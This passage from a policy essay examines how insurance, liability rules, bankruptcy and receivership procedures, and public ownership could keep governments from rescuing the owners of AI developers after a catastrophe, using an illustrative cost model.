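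They are probably right about everyday losses. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and most policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe. AI insurance could likewise work well for small claims but leave similar gaps in coverage for catastrophes.

### Whether the government would charge the right price

The three American programmes give little reason to trust a government to set the right price. One based its fee only on a reactor's size, one charges nothing in advance, and the third covers floods, but Congress limits how fast its premiums can rise. An AI developer would also know far more about its models than the officials setting its fee.

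Trout replies that nobody else would necessarily do better. Insurers have done reasonably well at pricing dangers they knew about, but the September 11 attacks and the long lockdowns of the coronavirus pandemic surprised them as much as they surprised governments. An insurer or agency whose only job was to look for AI catastrophes might at least anticipate more of them.

The fee does not have to be exactly right either. In the earlier model, if the government charged only half the correct fee but still lowered it whenever the developer became safer, the developer would spend $5.3bn a year on care. The yearly risk would be about 0.4%, compared with 0.2% under the correct fee and 1.7% under a flat fee. For officials, being able to tell whether a developer has become safer matters more than knowing the exact danger.

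### Whether a promise would make things worse

An explicit promise would remove any doubt developers had about a rescue. The developer in the earlier model saw an 80% chance of a rescue that would save half its owners' value. If it became certain of that rescue, it would cut its spending on care from $2.2bn to $1.8bn, and the yearly risk would rise from 1.7% to 2%.

A cap on liability could do much more damage. If five developers split a $20bn industry layer equally and owed nothing above it, each would stand to lose $4bn, apart from any harm to its own business. In the model, a developer with so little at stake spends nothing on care, and the yearly risk is 5%. A layered scheme with flat premiums could therefore be more dangerous than the unspoken guarantee it replaced.

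Trout's 2024 companion paper also proposes a cap, but one well above what the developer could pay. It suggests that raising the cap much beyond $200bn would do little to make developers more careful. With a cap at that level, the developer in the example would still lose all its assets in a catastrophe, so the cap itself would not weaken its incentive to be careful.

### Whether the industry would control the scheme

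Once an industry depends on a public scheme, it has a strong incentive to lobby for low prices and for the scheme to continue. The terrorism programme was set up for three years and may last at least 32. Developers would also own the mutual, and might prefer it to be a lenient inspector. Trout would require the mutual to have a high rating for financial strength, so that rating agencies would notice if it kept premiums too low, and would write an expiry date into the government's scheme. An expiry date did not end the terrorism programme, but the government did withdraw its original promise to the nuclear industry.

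Insurers might also lobby for weaker liability laws, because they pay less when victims find it harder to sue. But Trout cites a study of changes to American liability law in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence.

### Whether insurers would reduce harm or only lawsuits

A liability insurer loses money only when somebody brings a successful claim against its customer, so it can limit its losses either by preventing accidents or by helping the customer avoid blame for them. Critics of insurance as a form of regulation have found insurers encouraging customers to comply only superficially or to hide information. An AI insurer might similarly advise a developer not to write down its engineers' doubts about a model.

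According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied cyber insurance in 2025 for lessons about AI and concluded that it had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions and did not consistently enforce their requirements. They also reimbursed customers for ransom payments, which arguably helped finance further attacks.

Trout answers that AI developers should be strictly liable for catastrophes, so that they would have to pay even if their records showed they had been careful. A single compulsory insurer would also not lose customers to a more lenient rival. Even if it couldn't tell which developer was safest, it could charge more for larger operations, which might discourage developers from releasing risky products too widely. These replies are reasonable for a mutual with strong powers, but they are weaker as a defense of the ordinary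 competitive market that most AI insurers now hope to build.

### Punishing near misses instead

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes that courts award punitive damages against AI developers for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. These payments, made on top of compensation for the victims' actual losses, would reflect the larger disaster that the developer had risked. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Weil wrote with 36 co-authors, treats these damages as one possible part of a wider scheme.

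Suppose a catastrophe would do $800bn of harm beyond what a developer could pay, and 100 near misses reach the courts for every such catastrophe. If the developer had to pay an extra $8bn for each near miss, its payments would cover the missing $800bn on average. This would avoid much of the commitment problem, because the payments would fall due while the company was solvent and there was no emergency, so its owners could not count on the government to rescue them from paying.

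This approach fails if near misses are rare. If there were only two for every catastrophe, the developer would owe $400bn for each, which it could not pay either. Trout adds that courts have never used punitive damages this way and that doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Juries would have to guess how close an accident had come to a disaster, and their guesses would vary so much that a developer might benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on safety research.

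Weil's approach also gives developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so it would probably need compulsory reporting. An Illinois law signed in July 2026, for example, requires leading developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

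## Proposals to rule out a rescue, or to rescue the service and not its owners

Other proposals aim to prevent a rescue or to ensure that a developer's owners gain nothing from one. In the earlier example, the industry's failure would have done $400bn of damage, while a rescue and the broken promise together cost $200bn. A government's promise to refuse a rescue is believable only if something changes those amounts, whereas a rescue that leaves the owners with nothing does not depend on anyone believing such a promise.

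### Promises to refuse

On 29 October 2026, 13 House Democrats introduced a resolution against an AI bailout. They were led by Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee. According to the caucus's *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026), they want failed AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, and want federal help to go to workers and retirees. The draft text, Casar (2026), opposes emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, share purchases, debt guarantees and use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury controls. It also calls for executives who took excessive risks to give up whatever they bought with the proceeds.

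Luckey's *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (2026) explains that the resolution is not binding and does not change existing aid or bankruptcy laws. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. In late November, Senator Adam Schiff was planning a Senate version, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026).

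In *No More Bailouts*, a University of Massachusetts policy brief, Gerald Epstein and Marc Jarsulic (2026) propose that Congress pass a binding law requiring failing AI companies and their creditors to go through bankruptcy. Neither Congress nor the Federal Reserve could give them money.

These proposals are mainly about a market crash. Schiff's planned text refers to investors' "speculative bets", which would be a poor description of a company whose agents had shut down a power grid. The House resolution's title refers to stress in the AI market, but its main clauses, which oppose rescuing insolvent AI companies, don't specify a cause of insolvency. Epstein and Jarsulic's rule doesn't depend on the cause either, so it would apply to a developer bankrupted by victims' claims.

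All of these proposals would leave the government some ways to help the developer. It could limit victims' claims before the developer became insolvent, as Congress did for the airlines in 2001, or it could buy more of the developer's services. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, worries about a "slow bailout" through tax breaks and overpriced contracts.

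The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* that a bailout has already started. Its evidence includes tax credits, help with foreign sales and a $1bn federal loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, which will power Microsoft's data centres. Most of this is ordinary industrial subsidy, and it would not save a developer that owed hundreds of billions of dollars. But two of the institute's leaders also pointed out that long government contracts would give AI companies a steady income if private customers left, according to Common Dreams' *Ocasio-Cortez Says 'We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout' of AI Industry*. Such contracts could do the same if customers left after a catastrophe.

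### Whether bankruptcy would keep the models running

The best argument for refusing a rescue is that bankruptcy need not shut a company down. Under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, a company can keep operating and renegotiate its debts while a court holds off its creditors. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by Matthew Scherer, argues that this would work for technology companies, though not for banks. A bank in Chapter 11 might have to freeze its customers' money for months or years, whereas an AI developer's customers mostly need access to its models, which the company could keep providing during bankruptcy.

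The airline industry's history supports Scherer's argument. Nearly every major American airline went bankrupt or sold itself to a rival in the years after the 2001 bailout, and the industry kept operating. If bankruptcy worked as well for AI, the damage from letting developers fail might be far below $400bn, and a government could refuse a rescue fairly easily.

But a company in bankruptcy still has to pay for electricity, staff and computing. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, private lenders would not provide enough money, so the government lent about $30bn to keep it running. A developer that had been losing money before it caused a catastrophe would probably find borrowing even harder.

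The House resolution would oppose such a loan, because it rejects special assistance for the "sustainment" of an insolvent company's operations. A government would probably abandon this part of the resolution first. If hospitals were days away from losing their AI systems, ministers would face the same choice as before, and lending to the bankrupt company would look cheap.

### Whether a later Congress would keep its word

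One American Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing a law. In 2008 the House rejected the bank rescue, then approved it within four days. The rescue law prohibited the Treasury from again using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money-market funds, as it had done that September. Congress suspended the prohibition in March 2020, soon after the pandemic reached the United States.

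A law could still make a rescue harder by taking powers away from officials. Manríquez (2026) points out in *‘Let Them Fail’* that the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary can approve emergency loans without asking Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main banking reform after the 2008 crisis, stopped the Federal Reserve from using this power to save a single failing company, but it allowed programmes open to many. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, at least five borrowers must be eligible for such a programme. If a catastrophe stopped the whole AI industry, a programme for developers might meet that requirement.

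Requiring Congress to vote on every form of help would slow a rescue. A bankruptcy court might start dividing up the company before Congress acted, and the owners would have less hope of keeping anything. The delay would also hurt the hospitals and banks that needed the models, which would increase the pressure on Congress to act.

Members of Congress who had campaigned against bailouts would find it politically awkward to vote for one a year or two later. Casar wants an early vote in the next Congress to put every member on record, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll for that month's elections said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

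Breaking the promise seems unlikely to cost the government enough to deter it. In the earlier example, the cost would have to exceed $250bn, five times the assumed figure. Congress may also be unable to pass a binding law soon. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 but lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

Congress could make the more modest promise that existing shareholders of any company receiving emergency money would lose their shares. A government could keep this promise without closing anything, so it would have much less reason to break it in the next emergency.

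### How regulators are supposed to close a big bank

The Dodd-Frank Act tried to turn a promise of this kind into a procedure. It requires each of the largest banks to write a "living will", a plan for going through bankruptcy quickly without harming the financial system. Regulators can reject a bad plan and then restrict the bank's growth, make it hold more capital or eventually force it to sell businesses. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight biggest American banks. They later stopped Wells Fargo from expanding in certain ways until it had fixed its plan.

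The Treasury secretary can put a failing financial company under a receiver if ordinary bankruptcy would be too dangerous. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, must each first recommend this by a two-thirds vote. If the company objects, a court has 24 hours to decide.

The FDIC then takes over the company and dismisses the managers responsible for its failure. It can move the useful parts into a temporary "bridge" company and keep them running until it finds a buyer. Shareholders absorb the losses first, then unsecured creditors. The FDIC may borrow from the Treasury, but it has to repay the money from the company's assets or, if those fall short, from a charge on other large financial companies.

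The largest banks must also issue long-term bonds whose holders will take losses if the bank fails, so regulators and bondholders know beforehand who is supposed to pay. Regulators have never used the Dodd-Frank receivership, so nobody knows whether they would impose the losses in a real panic.

### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, collapsed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42bn in a single day. More than 90% of its deposits were above the FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit. Signature Bank failed two days later. Regulators closed both under older banking law, which also makes shareholders bear losses first and does not guarantee deposits above the insurance limit.

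The shareholders lost everything and the senior managers lost their jobs. But on 12 March the government announced that it would protect every depositor at both banks, including those with millions of dollars above the limit. It feared that large depositors would otherwise pull their money out of other medium-sized banks. The FDIC charged other banks for the cost, which it first estimated at about $16bn.

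Depositors lend money to their bank, so the government rescued lenders but not owners. Epstein and Jarsulic think this gave an implicit guarantee to large depositors at all other banks. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that Silicon Valley Bank was not on the official list of institutions whose failure could endanger the financial system. The bank had filed its first plan for its own failure only three months before it failed.

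Switzerland had a detailed plan for handling a failure of Credit Suisse, one of the world's largest banks, but did not follow it in March 2023. The finance minister later said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. Instead, the government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy Credit Suisse and offered to cover some of UBS's losses. Shareholders received about $3bn, while the holders of $17bn of bonds designed to take losses in a crisis got nothing.

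An AI developer's lenders might therefore expect protection even if the law required them to take losses. If everyone in the earlier model were certain that the owners would lose their $150bn but the lenders would get back their $50bn, the developer would spend $2.6bn a year on care, and the yearly risk of catastrophe would be 1.3%. The risk was 1.7% with the original expected rescue and 1% with no rescue, so even a procedure that protected all the lenders would remove about half of the added risk.

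### What an AI developer's receiver would need

The Dodd-Frank receivership applies only to financial companies, so Congress would have to pass a new law for AI developers. It would also have to choose a receiver. Nobody has closed a frontier AI developer, so the receiver would lack the kind of experience the FDIC has gained from closing more than 500 banks since 2008.

The receiver would first need the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. An independent custodian could keep an encrypted copy, along with the software needed to run the model, and replace it whenever the developer released a new model. But each copy is another target for thieves. If the model caused the catastrophe, the receiver would also need the authority to keep it switched off.

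The receiver would next need somewhere to run the model. Bankruptcy law generally stops suppliers from cancelling a contract just because a customer has gone bankrupt, but the customer must keep paying. The data centre may belong to another company. Ramzanali describes a $27bn data centre in Louisiana that Meta will use but that a separate company owns and borrowed money to build. If the receiver controlled only the developer, it would have to negotiate with the owners of such data centres.

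Many of those suppliers are also investors. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have put money into OpenAI and Anthropic and sell them chips or computing. A receiver that cancelled their shares might need their help right away, and they could ask for better treatment in return. The law could weaken their bargaining position by requiring every important computing contract to continue on the same terms for, say, six months after a failure.

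Employees whose shares had just become worthless would need a reason to stay, such as bonuses for those not to blame for the accident.

The developer would also need a buyer. General Motors got through this stage in 40 days in 2009, when a new company, mostly owned by the US government, bought the useful factories and brands. The old shareholders were left with almost nothing. But the new company did not take on the claims of people already injured by the old company's cars, who had to seek payment from what remained of the old company.

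After an AI catastrophe there could be thousands of such victims. A buyer would want the same protection from their claims, so the victims' compensation would depend on the sale price and on how their claims ranked against those of other creditors. Suppose the developer's $200bn of assets had to cover $1,000bn of victims' claims and $50bn of debt. If victims and lenders ranked equally, each would receive about 19 cents on the dollar. If the loans were secured on the developer's chips and buildings, the lenders could recover the whole $50bn first, as long as those assets kept their value.

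Congress could change this by requiring that victims be paid before lenders. Lenders would then lose everything in such a catastrophe, so they would have good reason to ask about safety before they lent. Without that change, letting a developer go bankrupt, as the House resolution proposes, could protect secured lenders almost as well as a bailout would.

A regulator could test some of these arrangements beforehand. It might ask a developer to hand over its weights for a weekend and see whether outside engineers could run the model for a few hospitals. If they could not, the regulator could limit the developer's new government contracts until it fixed the problem, much as bank regulators restricted Wells Fargo. A rehearsal would be more convincing than a written plan, though it wouldn't show how people would behave in a panic.

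### Public ownership

In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over and keep each failed developer, dividing it in two. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. Its data centres would become a regulated utility, owned locally or regionally as many water systems are. Executives and investors would get no "golden parachute", and researchers' pay would fall to civil service levels.

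Schneier and Sanders were writing about a market failure, but their plan fits a catastrophe in that it keeps the models available without protecting the owners. An insolvent company's shares would also be worth little, so the government should not have to pay much for them.

The owners might sue anyway. AIG's former chief executive used a company that held AIG shares to sue over the terms of the 2008 rescue. In 2015 a judge found that the government had exceeded its powers by taking most of AIG, but awarded no damages because the shareholders would have got nothing if AIG had gone bankrupt. An appeals court threw the case out in 2017. A clear law would help a government act quickly without worrying about such claims.

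Lower pay would be a bigger problem after a catastrophe than after a crash. Schneier and Sanders are content for dissatisfied researchers to leave, which might be fine if the company had only run out of money. But if its agents were still loose on the internet, the government would badly need those researchers. It would also have to regulate a dangerous business that it now owned, and officials might be slow to admit that their own laboratory's model was unsafe.

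*After the AI Crash* proposes a smaller public role. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies, but says the public should get something in return for any relief, such as shares. Congress could also turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, a government computing service. The paper is about over-investment and sets aside other crises, such as a national security incident. But after a catastrophe, an existing public cloud could serve the same purpose as the national computing reserve that Altman suggested.

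A government that bought shares in AI developers before a disaster could find it harder to refuse them a rescue. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), an opinion article, says that OpenAI's chief executive offered the government a 5% stake. If the dividends from such a stake went directly to citizens, the political pressure for a rescue would be greater, because millions of voters would lose income when a developer failed. A public fund that held shares in many industries would create less pressure to save any single company.

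### Making developers easier to replace

A government could also make its refusal more believable by depending less on the developers. If spare suppliers and emergency plans in the earlier example reduced the damage of the industry's failure from $400bn to $180bn, refusing a rescue would cost less than the $200bn needed to provide one. Developers would then believe the refusal and spend $3.2bn a year on care.

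On these invented numbers, the expected yearly cost of care and catastrophes would fall from about $22bn to $15bn. The country could spend up to $7bn a year on the preparations before they cost more than they saved.

Customers have protected themselves this way before. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer, it insisted on a second supplier, so Intel licensed the design to a rival, AMD. Since January 2025, European banks and insurers have had to keep plans for leaving any technology company that supports their critical services. Hospitals and power companies could be required to keep similar plans for AI models, and to practise switching once a year.

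Government agencies could follow the same rule and avoid giving one developer most of their work. But the White House has mainly pushed them to adopt AI faster. That may make the agencies more efficient, but each new task they can't do without AI strengthens the case for a rescue.

Extra suppliers would not help if a catastrophe stopped the whole industry. A better backup might be an older model that had run safely for years, or software that used no AI. Some hospital work could be done with paper forms, which hospitals already use when their computers fail. These substitutes would be slower, but they would give a government time to replace a failed developer's owners.

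The Open Markets Institute and Ramzanali both want to separate AI development from the ownership of data centres. Ramzanali compares this to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which barred deposit-taking banks from much of the riskier investment business. A catastrophe that ruined a developer would then be less likely to interrupt the ordinary computing that thousands of unrelated businesses now rent from the same company.

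Separation could also make developers less careful, because a smaller company would have less to lose by taking risks. A large technology company that owned both businesses might have enough money to pay for a $1,000bn catastrophe. In the model, it would spend $6.4bn a year on care, while an independent developer with $200bn would spend $3.2bn. The government could, however, more easily let the independent developer fail.

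### The cost of refusing

Defenders of public support reply that firmly refusing a rescue could do more harm than the carelessness the refusal is meant to prevent. David Sacks promised in November 2025 that there would be no AI bailout. Later that month, according to the Open Markets Institute, he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "We can’t afford to go backwards". Sacks was arguing about a crash, but a catastrophe that stopped the industry would also end much of that investment, and it would cut off access to the models.

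Critics of bailouts accept part of this. In a crisis that threatened the whole economy, Epstein and Jarsulic would let the Federal Reserve cut interest rates and lend to states, small businesses and workers, to help the people around the failed companies rather than the companies themselves. But lower interest rates would also help any AI developer with large debts. As Farhi and Tirole showed for banks, firms that expect such help have a reason to take the same risks together.

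Even a refusal aimed only at lenders can backfire. In September 2008 the FDIC closed Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, and some of its bondholders lost heavily. Timothy Geithner, who later became Treasury secretary, argues in his memoir *Stress Test* (2014) that this frightened lenders away from Wachovia, a larger bank that needed saving within days. Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC, has defended the decision. If lenders to one AI developer lost everything after a catastrophe, lenders to other developers might demand their money back, even from those that had done nothing wrong.

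This is a good reason not to impose unplanned losses on lenders during an emergency. It is a weaker objection to rules that lenders have known about for years, because they would have charged for the risk and limited how much they lent. It doesn't justify saving the shareholders, who can't start a run on a company because they can't demand their money back from it.
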